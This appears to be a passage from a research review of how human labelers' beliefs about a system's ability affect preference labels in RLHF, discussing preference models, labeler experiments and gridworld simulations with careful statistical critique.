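An earlier model is similar but does not specify which policy the labeler has in mind. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) add up the rewards in the partial trajectory and the labeler's estimate of the rewards that will follow, which can be inaccurate. They call the total the bootstrapped return. In chess, for example, no reward comes until the game ends, so someone comparing two short stretches of play has to judge them by the positions they lead to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same formula and describes its two parts as realised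 and anticipated rewards.

The table shows what each model predicts for the example.

| Preference model | Lead of the risky action | Chance of choosing it | What the labeler has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 50% | The rewards shown |
| Regret | 1 | 88% | The best possible behaviour |
| Belief-based, expecting 90% wins | 0.8 | 83% | The system after training |
| Belief-based, expecting 40% wins | −0.2 | 40% | The system after training |
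| SP3O, system now wins 40%, correct estimate | −0.2 | 40% | The system as it is now |

If a training algorithm uses the wrong model of how labelers choose, it can learn a false reward from their beliefs. Suppose labelers choose the risky action 83 per cent of the time because they expect the system to win. An algorithm that assumes they judge by partial return can fit these choices only by assigning the risky action an immediate reward 0.8 points higher than the safe one, although the true immediate rewards are equal. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies this kind of error for labels that follow the regret model.

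### Where the clip starts and stops

Both segments in the example start from the same state. When the starting states differ, models that gave the same answer in that example can give opposite answers. Suppose, as before, that a car gets 10 points for arriving and loses 1 for every minute on the road. One clip shows a car a minute from its destination that spends a minute circling the block. The other shows a car six minutes away that drives straight towards its destination for a minute. Assume both cars drive perfectly afterwards and later rewards are not discounted.

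Each car loses 1 point during its clip, so the clips have equal partial return. The first car ends its clip a minute away and is expected to earn 9 more points, for a total of 8. The second ends five minutes away and is expected to earn 5 more, for a total of 4. The first clip is therefore better under bootstrapped return and SP3O, but the second is better under regret, because the first car wasted a minute and the second wasted no time. A labeler asked to pick "the better clip" isn't told whether to compare the cars' prospects or their driving.

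Where the clip ends also matters. Suppose the risky segment in the earlier example continues for one more step and shows the system winning. Partial return now gives it a lead of 1 point and a probability of 88 per cent, and the belief-based model gives the same result whatever the labeler believes. A labeler who expected the system to win 40 per cent of the time values the risky action at −0.2 and gives the winning action an advantage of 1.2. For a labeler who expected 90 per cent, the figures are 0.8 and 0.2. Both pairs add up to 1. Knox and colleagues note that regret likewise makes the same predictions as partial return when both segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance events.

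In these models, beliefs about ability therefore have most influence when the clip stops before the outcome is clear. They can still matter after a complete clip if the outcome depended on chance. If a car can skid on a wet road, for example, the labeler's estimate of that risk still counts after a drive that happened to go well. But once the clip has shown the whole drive, the belief-based formula ignores the risk that the car will choose to steer badly next time. Real labelers may still wonder whether the car could drive that well again, so their beliefs could affect labels in a way the formula leaves out.

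### What people chose in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested partial return against regret with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. The participants judged a delivery van moving around a grid of 10 by 10 squares. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep cost 50. Each ordinary square cost 1 dollar and each brick square 2, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The participants learned these rules by driving the van, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

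Cross-entropy loss measures how well each model predicted people's choices, with lower values for better predictions. The loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. These are roughly equivalent to giving people's actual choices probabilities of 57, 54 and 50 per cent, respectively. Regret predicted the choices better than partial return did, but it left much of what people did unexplained.

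A more specific test supports the idea that people look beyond the rewards in a segment. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people more often chose the segment in which the van's position improved more. This correlation was at least 0.3 in both groups of pairs that were large and varied enough to test.

Regret also did better when the researchers used the preferences to train a policy for the van. With sets of about 18 to 90 preferences, it produced a nearly optimal policy more often than partial return did. With about 180 or more, both models always produced one. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve partial return's results. Without that batch, partial return produced policies worse than moving at random.

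These results are good evidence that people consider where a clip leaves the van, at least in a simple game whose rules they have just learned. They are much weaker evidence that people imagine perfect driving afterward. Someone who expected a competent but imperfect van would also prefer clips that leave it closer to its destination, and the comparison did not include a model based on that expectation. The participants had also driven the van, so some may have imagined their own next moves.

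### Imagining how an answer continues

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply a similar idea to written reasoning. They argue that when people judge an unfinished solution, they imagine how it will continue and compare it with what the writer could have done instead. People can therefore prefer an unfinished argument to another if they expect it to end well, and reject it if they expect it to go wrong. Their method, RePO, scores each step by comparing the best achievable value with the value of taking that step and then continuing with the policy that produced the text.

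The researchers assumed that people judge reasoning this way, citing earlier psychological research on how people imagine future events and alternatives to what happened. They did not measure whether people do, or ask anyone what they expected an unfinished solution to lead to. Their training data consisted of about 16,000 synthetic preference pairs and about 69,000 pairs of mathematical solutions in which a correct answer always beat an incorrect one.

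RePO's test results are good but do little to settle the psychological question. On AlpacaEval 2, where another language model judges the answers, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with RePO won 55 per cent of comparisons after a correction for length. DPO, a widely used method that does not take the continuation into account, won 33 per cent. But KTO, which is based on a different theory, that people weigh losses more heavily than gains, won 52 per cent and beat RePO on another test, Arena-Hard, by 64 per cent to 60.

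In a further experiment, Kim and colleagues cut the last 16 to 80 tokens (words or parts of words), including the answer, from correct solutions and labeled the shortened versions as worse than the full ones. Adding 30,000 such pairs raised a smaller model's score on school mathematics problems from 72.6 to 77.7 per cent with DPO, but left it almost unchanged at about 80 per cent with RePO. The researchers conclude that RePO already contains a preference for finished solutions, which they describe as typical of human judgement. But a rule assigned the labels, so the experiment does not show how a person would judge a solution that stops before the answer.

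## Do labels change when beliefs about the system change?

Labels probably do change, but the most direct evidence is a single experiment that found a modest effect. The belief-based formula is hard to test because researchers have to change what people believe about a system without changing anything else.

### The driving study

Dandekar and colleagues compared three groups. One watched a video of competent driving, one watched a video of crashes, and one watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of drives, believing that their answers would help improve a self-driving car. All the drives were legal, and in each pair one was faster and the other more cautious.

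None of the drives broke the law, so a labeler had no obvious reason to reject the faster one based on the driving shown. But as on the cliff road, a labeler who expects the car to be clumsy should choose the cautious drive more often.

Of the 259 participants, 146 passed the researchers' checks, and the analysis covered 138 of them, 46 in each group. The researchers kept only the answers given with extremely high confidence and averaged them into one score per person. They then compared the groups with a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks everyone by score and checks whether the groups' average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. The p-value was 0.033, so if the videos made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about one in 30 such studies.

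The difference was between the two groups that had watched a video (p = 0.015). People who had seen competent driving favoured the faster drives more than people who had seen crashes. The effect size, measured by Cliff's delta, was 0.31, on a scale from 0, where the groups' scores overlap completely, to 1, where everyone in one group scores higher than everyone in the other. Ignoring ties, a random person who had seen competent driving would favour speed more than a random person who had seen crashes about 66 times in 100. The groups were small, so the estimate is imprecise, with a rough 95 per cent range of 0.07 to 0.55.

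The pairwise p-value of 0.015 looks too low given the overall p-value of 0.033. Researchers who compare three pairs of groups usually raise each p-value because each extra comparison adds a chance of a false positive. With an overall value of 0.033 and groups of equal size, the standard follow-up (Dunn's test with a Bonferroni correction) cannot give a corrected value below about 0.027. The 0.015 may be uncorrected, or it may come from a slightly different sample, such as all 146 people who passed the checks. The overall test is significant either way, though not by much.

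Neither video group differed significantly from the group that watched nothing, but the study was too small to rule out an effect. If the no-video group's true average lay halfway between those of the two video groups, a comparison of 46 people with 46 would detect the difference only about one time in four. The study therefore doesn't establish whether the competent driving made people bolder, the crashes made them more careful, or both. It also doesn't establish what labelers assume when nobody has shown them anything, which is the usual situation in practice.

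### Which answers counted

Keeping only the most confident answers makes a small effect easier to see. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, people choose almost at random when two clips are nearly equal, so dropping hesitant answers removes noise. But this filter could mislead if the videos changed how sure people were without changing what they chose.

Suppose everyone prefers the faster drive in 9 pairs and the cautious drive in 6, whichever video they watched, but only extremely confident answers are counted. Someone who watched the competent video is extremely confident about 6 of the fast choices and 2 of the cautious ones, so 75 per cent of the counted answers favour speed. Someone who watched the crash video is that confident about 3 fast choices and 4 cautious ones, so the figure falls to 43 per cent. The groups look very different, although their choices are the same. Such a shift in confidence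 would still be interesting, but it would not affect a training run that uses every label. Comparing the groups on all 15 answers shows whether their choices differ or only their confidence does.

The checks that reduced the sample from 259 people to 146 could cause a similar problem. They improved the data if they removed careless people equally from all three groups. But if people who had just watched crashes were more or less likely to fail the checks, the remaining groups differed in more than the video.

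Averaging each person's answers is easier to defend. One person's 15 answers tend to be correlated, so treating all 2,070 answers from 138 people as independent would make the result look far more certain than it is. But averaging loses some information. Someone with one confident answer counts as much as someone with twelve, and the score doesn't show which pairs of drives produced the difference. The pairs matter because a belief about the car's skill should affect choices most where the faster drive leaves little room for error. If the videos shifted choices just as much where both drives were easy, a change of mood would be a better explanation. A multilevel model, which estimates differences between people and between pairs at the same time, could use every answer without treating them all as independent.

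The researchers measured participants' beliefs by asking for written answers and having GPT-4 rate how capable the car sounded. An open question lets people describe the car in their own words without suggesting a figure. However, a participant who writes that the car runs into things may be describing only the video, not the car they expect after training. Comparing GPT-4's ratings with those of human readers can't settle this, because it only tests whether GPT-4 rated the text accurately. The ratings also aren't probabilities of success, so they can't be put into the belief-based formula to test whether its predicted labels match the real ones. The question appears to have gone only to the two groups that watched a video, so there is no record of what the third group believed.

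### A worse car or a more frightening road

Dandekar and colleagues conclude that beliefs about a system's ability affect preferences and that simple interventions can change those beliefs. The crash video is the weak point of this inference, because it may have changed preferences by reminding people that car crashes are terrible rather than by lowering their opinion of this car.

In the cliff road example, these two effects produce the same label. With the numbers used earlier, the long road becomes the better choice once the risk of a fall exceeds 3.7 per cent. A labeler who puts the risk at 2.5 per cent therefore chooses the cliff road. If a video of crashes makes a fall seem twice as bad, the threshold drops to 1.9 per cent, and the labeler chooses the long road even though their opinion of the car has not changed.

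The ratings of people's written answers do little to show whether the video changed labels by teaching people about the car or by frightening them. They can show that the two groups described the car differently, but the video could have both changed opinions of the car and increased fear, and the fear could explain most of the change in labels. Showing labelers what a system can do would be a sensible remedy if people learned something about the car, but if they became afraid, the same crash video would make them cautious even about a car that never crashes.

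People may also have chosen labels to teach the car. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, cite earlier work in which annotators adjusted their answers because they believed they were shaping a learning system, and sometimes overrode their own judgement to instil a norm. A person who has watched a car crash might choose the cautious drive every time to teach caution, even when the faster one seems fine. The label would then depend on a belief about the car, but not in the way the formula describes.

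It is also unclear whether the videos changed people's beliefs about how the car would drive after training, which is what the formula concerns. The videos showed only how the car drove at the time. An optimistic viewer could watch the crashes, assume that training will stop them, and keep preferring the faster drives. The measured effect would then be smaller than the effect of the belief itself.

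A stronger design would show everyone the same uneventful footage and tell different groups that the trained car fails on one drive in 10, one in 30 or one in 200. Before labeling, participants would give their own numerical estimate of the risk and say how bad they thought a crash would be. Another group would watch the crash video but learn that it showed a different car. If that group also became cautious, fear would be the more likely cause. The numbers would also allow a sharper test, because the formula predicts the level of risk at which a labeler should switch from one drive to the other, and general alarm would not be expected to produce a switch at that level.

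### The dog that had been bad

Animal trainers often praise a poor first attempt and stop praising the same performance once the animal can do better. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people treat artificial learners the same way. Researchers had already noticed that people give less feedback as training goes on, but this might have been because the trainers were getting tired.

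Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to walk across a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. The researchers told them that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed them examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest route that avoided them. After each step, participants moved a slider between −50 and 50, marked with punishments such as scolding and a mild electric shock at one end and praise and treats at the other.

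The dog didn't learn anything, because the researchers had programmed all three of its walks. The first two were bad, alright or good depending on the group, and the third was always alright. Everyone therefore judged the same first step on the third walk, after the same number of walks, and the groups differed only in how the dog had walked before.

| First two walks | Mean feedback on the same step | Median |
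|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Most trainers of a bad dog praised a step that most trainers of the other dogs punished. Feedback after bad walks differed from feedback in each of the other groups (p < 0.01, corrected for multiple comparisons). The evidence that this feedback was positive overall is weaker (p < 0.05, one-sided test), and the mean is so far below the median that some trainers must have punished the improved dog quite hard.

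MacGlashan and colleagues explain the pattern by the step's advantage, which is how much better it is than the dog's usual behaviour. Suppose the bad route is worth 2 points, the alright one 6 and the good one 10. Taking the alright route is then 4 points better than usual for a bad dog, the same as usual for an alright dog, and 4 points worse for a good dog. Trainers who give feedback in proportion to the advantage would reward the bad dog, give the alright dog no feedback, and punish the good dog.

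This explanation fits the first and third groups but not the middle one. People whose dog had been alright all along gave it the lowest average score, though not significantly lower than the score from people whose dog had been good. They may have been losing patience with a dog that had ignored their feedback on two walks. The experiment clearly shows that people take the learner's past behaviour into account, but it is weaker evidence that they calculate anything like an advantage.

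### From praise to comparisons

Although the dog experiment is often a natural parallel to the driving study, the effect it found need not appear when people compare two clips. With the same invented values, the alright and good routes have advantages of 4 and 8 for a bad dog, and −4 and 0 for a good dog. The good route leads by 4 points in both cases, so the predicted label is the same. The dog's history changes the standard people use to judge a single step, but that standard cancels out when both clips start from the same state.

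A belief can change such a comparison only if it changes what people expect to happen after the action, as when a labeler thinks the car will lose control further along the cliff. The dog experiment didn't test this. Its results apply more directly to systems that learn from ratings of single actions, or from pairs of clips that start in different situations, where the two standards may not cancel out.

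The finding has practical consequences for learning from ratings. MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning algorithm called COACH, which treats each piece of feedback as an estimate of the advantage and adjusts the policy directly. They compared it with TAMER, an older method that treats feedback as a fixed score for an action, whatever the learner's current skill. In one test, a small wheeled robot had to stay still when it saw a ball and drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. The trainer rewarded TAMER many times in quick succession for staying near the ball, then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but it drove off after the trainer gave it a single reward for this. That reward was less than the total it had received before, so TAMER lowered its estimate of the value of staying.

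Trainers may reasonably give less praise as a skill becomes reliable, but TAMER interprets weaker praise as a sign that the behaviour has got worse. With COACH, any positive feedback for continuing the behaviour strengthens it. A robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in less than two minutes, although the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how the method worked. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended the approach.

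COACH is still vulnerable to trainers' mistaken beliefs. A trainer would have to know the learner's policy to give feedback equal to the advantage, but in practice the trainer guesses the policy by watching the learner. MacGlashan and colleagues left for future work how people picture a learner's policy and how that picture differs from the real one.

A robot can help people judge its ability by showing what it has learned. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019) describes an experiment in which people teach a robot which bin an object belongs in. In one condition, the robot indicates its best guess and moves at a speed that reflects its confidence. In another, it indicates its guess at a fixed speed, and in a third, it gives no indication. The researchers hypothesized that the signals help teachers follow the robot's progress, that teachers change their strategy as a result,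 and that the robot then learns more. A study of labelers could likewise measure beliefs, labels and learning separately. The driving study measured labels and, less precisely, beliefs, but it did not train a car on the labels.

### Changing the question

Labels can also change when beliefs about ability do not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people the rules and rewards of a delivery game like the one in Knox and colleagues' study. They then tried to influence people's choices, but not what people wanted, so that the labels would fit the preference model the training algorithm assumes, either partial return (the rewards inside the clip) or regret (how far the driving falls short of the best possible).

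In the first experiment, the screen displayed each clip's partial return or regret. Nobody told participants to use the number, but their choices shifted towards the displayed quantity. This method is impractical because a developer who could calculate the true rewards would not need labelers. In the second, the researchers taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and gave them practice with feedback. They repeated this by training people in the delivery game and then collecting labels in a different game about a spaceship. Finally, they changed only the question on the screen. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" The version meant to encourage labeling by partial return was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the version for regret was "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

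| What changed | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number shown beside each clip | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, same game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, different game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Wording of the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Not significant |

The researchers suspect that participants got tired from working out regret in one game and then learning another, and that group did report more trouble concentrating. Training also had less room to help, because untrained participants' choices already fitted regret fairly well.

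Labels that fitted the assumed formula better usually produced better policies. The exception was in the delivery game, where training people to follow partial return made their labels fit that formula better but produced worse policies. The researchers attribute this to partial return, because labels that follow it can fail to determine the best policy.

Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, the researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would consider where the van ended up as well as the rewards on the way. The shift in that direction was not significant, but the answers moved significantly towards regret, which measures the quality of the decision regardless of where the tunnel happened to send the van.

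These p-values look stronger than those in the driving study, but they come from fewer people. The tests compared individual answers, so ten participants with 50 answers each supplied 500 data points. If one participant misread the question, that mistake could appear 50 times. Dandekar and colleagues used a stricter test by averaging each person's answers.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not try to change labelers' beliefs about what the van could do, so their results do not show that beliefs about ability matter. But their questions could help explain the driving result. Asking about immediate outcomes directs labelers to judge only what happens in the clip, which should leave little room for beliefs about how the car will drive later. Under that question, the crash video's effect should shrink if the video works by lowering people's opinion of the car, but largely remain if it works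 by frightening them, because a fast drive looks just as alarming whichever question they are asked.

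## What happens to a system whose labelers over- or underestimate it?

Labelers who overestimate a system teach it to take actions that work only if it acts skilfully afterwards, while those who underestimate it teach it to avoid situations it could have handled. The main experimental evidence is a simulation by Dandekar and colleagues, in which accurate beliefs usually gave the best results, with one clear exception.

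### Too much confidence and too little

In the safe-or-risky example, the safe action ends the task with 0 points, and the risky one leads to a win (+1) or a loss (−1). If labelers expect the system to win 90 per cent of the time but it really wins 40 per cent, the mistake reaches the trained system in four steps:

1. A labeler watches a clip of the risky action, which stops before the outcome, and assumes that a win will probably follow.
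2. The risky action therefore seems to be worth 0.8 points, and 83 per cent of the labels favour it.
3. Training makes the system choose the risky action.
4. The system wins 40 per cent of the time and loses 60 per cent, so it averages −0.2 points. The safe action would have given it 0.

If the system would win 90 per cent of the time but labelers expect it to win only 40 per cent, the risky action seems worth −0.2 points to them and gets only 40 per cent of the labels. The system learns to end the task safely and scores 0, when it could have averaged 0.8 by taking the risky action.

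The size of the labelers' error matters less than whether it changes which action looks better. The risky action is worth taking if the system's chance of winning is above 50 per cent. If labelers assume 55 per cent when the true chance is 95, they are wrong by 40 percentage points, but most of their labels still favour the right action. If they assume 55 per cent when the true chance is 45, they are wrong by only 10 percentage points, but most of their labels favour the wrong action. The system then loses an average of 0.1 points each time it takes the risk. It would lose the same amount if labelers had assumed 100 per cent, because the loss depends only on the true chance of winning.

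Labelers also do no harm if they overestimate what follows both actions by the same amount, say 0.3 points, because the difference between the scores stays the same and so do the labels. Errors do harm when they favour one action over the other. In this example, the errors for the two actions can hardly be equal, because the safe action ends the task and leaves nothing to misjudge.

### Why more labels may not help

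More labels cannot remove an error that labelers share. *SP3O* includes a formula that shows why, for labelers who have to estimate what the current policy will earn after a segment ends. With probability 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of the policy is at most

(1 / (1 − γ)) × √(L × ln(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) × ν

Here L is the number of steps in a segment, N is the total number of steps labelers watch for each update, γ is the discount factor, and ν is the largest error labelers can make about what follows a segment. The first part is sampling error, which shrinks as labelers watch more steps. The second part comes from labelers' mistaken estimates and does not contain N, so only longer segments or better estimates reduce it.

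Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, labelers can be wrong by up to 1 point, and the limit has to hold 95 per cent of the time. Reward in the model is at most 1 point per step, so the highest possible value is 10.

| Steps per segment | Limit on error, 10,000 steps watched | Limit on error, 1,000,000 steps watched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.19 | 1.02 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.22 |

A hundred times as much viewing barely lowers the limit with one-step segments but lowers it by more than three quarters with 20-step segments, because the longer clips show more of what labelers would otherwise have to guess. The formula gives an upper limit, so the actual error may be much smaller. The formula also concerns the estimated value of a policy and does not directly predict how the trained system will perform.

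### When the mistake becomes a false goal

A mistaken belief can also change what the algorithm infers about people's goals. Marklund and Van Roy describe a robot that should reach a treasure on a grid as quickly as possible. One labeler wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, near the treasure. This labeler prefers a clip in which the robot moves left, though that way is a dead end. If the algorithm has the correct layout and is designed as if the labeler knows it too, it can explain the choice only by inferring a large reward at the left edge. The robot then learns to go there instead of to the treasure.

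This labeler is wrong about the environment, but a wrong belief about ability could have the same effect. In the cliff road example, labelers who expect a clumsy car will prefer the long road. An algorithm that assumes they expect perfect driving will attribute their choice to something else, perhaps a dislike of the cliff road itself. If developers later train a much better car on the same learned reward, it will avoid the cliff road too, although the labelers' reason no longer applies.

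### The cliff in reinforcement learning textbooks

Reinforcement learning courses often use a similar cliff to compare two ways for a system to estimate the value of its own actions. The shortest path across a grid runs along the edge of a cliff, and the system sometimes moves at random instead of choosing the move it rates best. *Q-learning* and *SARSA*, two standard algorithms, both update their estimate of an action from the reward it brings and the value of what comes next:

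- Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action
- SARSA: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

*SARSA* stands for state, action, reward, state, action, the five items it uses in each update. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) includes a simulation in which each move had a 30 per cent chance of being random. The Q-learning system learned to walk right beside the cliff, which is the best path if every later move is also the best one. The SARSA system kept a safe distance because its estimates included its own random moves.

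Q-learning therefore resembles a labeler who expects perfect behaviour, and SARSA resembles one who expects the system to keep making its current mistakes. Which expectation is right depends on how the system will act after training. Developers often have a Q-learning system make random moves during training so that it explores, then turn those moves off. Without them, walking along the edge is safe and SARSA's longer path wastes time. If the random moves continue, the Q-learning system will sometimes fall.

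The random moves can also fade gradually. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that SARSA learns the same values as Q-learning if the system keeps trying every action but chooses the best one more and more reliably. A labeler whose belief kept pace with a system's progress would shift their preferences similarly, favouring the detour early in training and the edge later. The comparison is limited because both algorithms learn from actual rewards, whereas a labeler may never compare their expectation with the system's actual performance.

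### The gridworld experiment

Dandekar and colleagues tested the effect of labelers' mistaken beliefs about a system's ability in a 7-by-7 grid with cliffs. They limited the system's ability by adding noise to its actions at a level of 0, 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. The higher the level, the more of its moves went wrong. Simulated labelers assumed one of the same four levels, which gave 16 combinations of real and assumed ability. For each combination, the researchers trained a system on labels for 100 trajectories and ran the training with 20 different random seeds.

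The noise a labeler assumes could matter a great deal near a cliff. If stray moves go in a random direction, one in four of those made beside a cliff goes over the edge. If we ignore moves that take the system away from the edge, walking five squares along it carries a 12 per cent risk of falling at noise 0.1, 32 per cent at 0.3 and 49 per cent at 0.5. A labeler who assumes 0.3 for a system that never slips will therefore judge a safe route to be seriously dangerous.

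The training method, contrastive preference learning, fits the policy to the labels without a reward model. It also uses the Bradley-Terry rule, but it scores a segment by how probable its actions are under the policy. Training adjusts the policy until the segments that labelers preferred tend to score higher.

The table shows how the systems' average returns compared.

| Actual noise | Labelers assumed the actual level | Labelers assumed another level |
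|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 1.71 to 3.49 |
| 0.1 | 1.47 | 3.11 if they assumed no noise, the best result at this level |
| 0.3 | Best result | Close behind if they assumed no noise, clearly lower otherwise |
| 0.5 | Best result | Lower, but not steadily lower as the error grew |

Only returns within the same row allow a fair comparison of labelers, because a system that slips more often will fall more often whatever the labels.

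The largest effect is in the top row, where the system made no slips. The return was 7.92 when labelers knew this, and less than half of that under the best of the three mistaken beliefs. All three were underestimates, so this is good evidence that underestimating a capable system can substantially reduce its return, at least in this grid.

The second row goes against the general pattern. Labelers who assumed no noise overestimated the system, yet their labels produced a return of 3.11, more than twice the 1.47 from labelers with the correct belief. The accuracy of labelers' beliefs is therefore not the only thing that affects the return.

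At noise 0.3, the correct belief did best, but its lead over the assumption of no noise is uncertain. The interval for the correct belief's return extended down to −3.89, and the interval for the no-noise belief extended up to −3.86. This slight overlap does not rule out a difference. When two intervals of equal width just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.006 if they are 95 per cent intervals, and about 0.16 if they show one standard error either side. The intervals for the other two beliefs did not overlap with that of the correct one.

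In the last row, the correct belief again did best, and the other three were all overestimates. But returns did not fall steadily as the overestimate grew, so the distance between the assumed and actual noise poorly predicts how much a mistake will lower returns. This fits the safe-or-risky example, where a small error can reverse the label even though a larger one can be harmless.

The correct belief came first in three of the four rows. If all four beliefs were equally good, this would happen by chance about one time in 20. The large gap in the top row makes the evidence stronger than this count suggests, but the experiment does not show that a more accurate belief is always better.

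The regret model's labelers expect perfection, which in this grid means assuming no noise. That assumption did surprisingly little harm while the system was fairly reliable. It was correct at noise 0, gave the best result at 0.1, and came close to the best at 0.3, but it did worse than the correct belief at 0.5.

### How an exaggerated belief can help

One possible reason for the result at noise 0.1 is that exaggerated beliefs can make labels more decisive. In the safe-or-risky example, if a system wins 60 per cent of the time, the risky action is the right one and is worth 0.2 points. Labelers who know the win rate choose it 60 per cent of the time. Labelers who expect the system to win every time value the action at 1 point and choose it 88 per cent of the time.

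This can affect training in two ways. First, when there are few labels, the wrong action can get more of them by chance. With ten labels, this happens about one time in six for the accurate labelers and less than one time in 1,000 for the overconfident ones. Second, the training method may produce a policy only as decisive as the labels. Contrastive preference learning has a setting that controls this. With it set to 1, a system trained on unlimited one-step comparisons would choose the risky action exactly as often as the labelers did, averaging 0.12 points after accurate labels and 0.18 after overconfident ones.

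The same calculation changes the losses worked out earlier, which assumed that the system always takes the action most labelers prefer.

| Actual chance of winning | Chance labelers assume | Return if the system follows the majority | Return if it copies the proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 0 | −0.08 |
| 40% | 90% | −0.2 | −0.17 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 40% | 0 | 0.32 |

Copying the proportions softens both mistakes, because the system sometimes does what the minority preferred. It also makes accurate labels less useful.

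It isn't clear whether this explains the gridworld result. Researchers could test it by making the labels equally decisive for every belief and checking whether the advantage of assuming no noise disappears. Labelers with the "correct" belief were right only about the noise, and a system that has learned from 100 trajectories may also make mistakes because it has learned the task badly. Labelers who allowed for those mistakes would have a lower opinion of the system, so the mistakes cannot explain why a higher opinion worked better.

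### What simulated labelers can show

Software, not people, labeled the drives across the grid, using an assumed noise level. The experiment therefore shows what can happen if labelers judge by their beliefs about ability, but not whether people do. The driving study provides some evidence that they do, with a modest effect on their choices. Together, the two studies don't establish that showing labelers a different video could more than double a system's return, because the simulated beliefs differed by exact amounts and governed every label.

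Unlike people, simulated labelers don't get tired or frightened, and changing their belief about the system doesn't change their goals. Differences within a row can therefore be attributed to the belief and chance. Showing people a crash video can't separate the effect of belief from the effect of fear.

The grid experiment also used a discount factor of 0.7, so a reward five moves ahead counted for only 17 per cent of its full amount, and one ten moves ahead for less than 3 per cent. Labelers' assumptions about the next few moves therefore mattered much more than their assumptions about later ones. A wrong belief can change the labels more in tasks where success depends on a long run of correct steps, though the experiment cannot show how much worse the results would be.

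### Why too much caution is hard to notice

Overestimating a system tends to expose the mistake, because the system keeps taking the risky action and its failures appear in the rollouts. Labelers who see these failures can lower their opinion of the system. If labelers underestimate a system, it learns to avoid the states where it would have shown its skill. Its rollouts then contain few failures, which can look like proof that caution works. This is an inference from how training collects data, not an experimental result. The gridworld experiment did not test it, because the researchers trained each system on a single set of trajectories and did not let labelers revise their beliefs.

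Suppose the system would win 90 per cent of the time when it takes a risky action, but it takes that action in only one run out of 100. If labelers need to see ten attempts before they change their minds, they must wait for about 1,000 runs. They may wait even longer, because software shows them only some of the clips, and they learn nothing about the system's skill from a clip that stops before the outcome.

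Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people, called the hot stove effect after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. People avoid something after a bad first experience and so never find out that the experience was unusual, but after a misleadingly good one they try again and soon learn the truth. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) cites experimental support for the effect and research that uses it to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. The paper shows that the bias appears even if a bad impression only makes people sample something less, whereas earlier theory assumed that they avoided it altogether. Reduced sampling is closer to the position of a labeler who still sees an occasional risky clip.

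For instance, suppose many people each watch three attempts by a system that wins 60 per cent of the time. Those who see at least two wins watch 27 more attempts, and the rest watch only three more. About 35 per cent of the observers are in the second group, and their final estimates of the success rate average 44 per cent, which would still make them choose the safe action. The first group's estimates average 62 per cent. The average across everyone is 55 per cent, which is too low, even though nobody reasoned badly about what they saw. This is only an analogy for preference-based training, where the system's policy controls which clips exist and labelers do not decide what to watch.

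Random behavior can break the cycle. A system that acts at random at the start of training may enter risky states often, so labelers can see what happens there, although they see it when the system is least skilled. Random exploration later in training can also help. In one simulation in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, occasional random moves made a system more likely to discover a distant goal with a high reward instead of settling for a lower one, though the effect was less reliable at lower learning rates. But exploration can do harm where mistakes are serious. In the article's cliff example, more random moves only led to more falls.

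Labelers who underestimate a system can make their estimate come true. A system that avoids the cliff road gets no practice on it and may never become good at driving there. Labelers might assume that the car would fall once in ten drives, when after proper practice it would have fallen once in 100. A test of the finished car might well find a rate close to one in ten. The test would confirm their belief about that car without showing that different labels could have produced a better one.

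## What should labelers assume, and what does a wrong assumption cost?

An accurate belief is not always the best one for a labeler to hold, because labelers who expect a car to drive clumsily may train it to do so. Dandekar and colleagues therefore judge a belief by the system it leads to, and call it ideal if no other belief would lead to a better system. They also derive a limit on how much a labeler's mistake can reduce the return. The limit holds for a single mistake as long as the ideal belief is accurate, but several mistakes together can reduce the return by up to twice the limit.

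### Perfect, present or reachable

Labelers might expect the system to behave perfectly, to keep behaving as it does now, or to behave as well as training could make it. In this invented example, each expectation leads to a different label.

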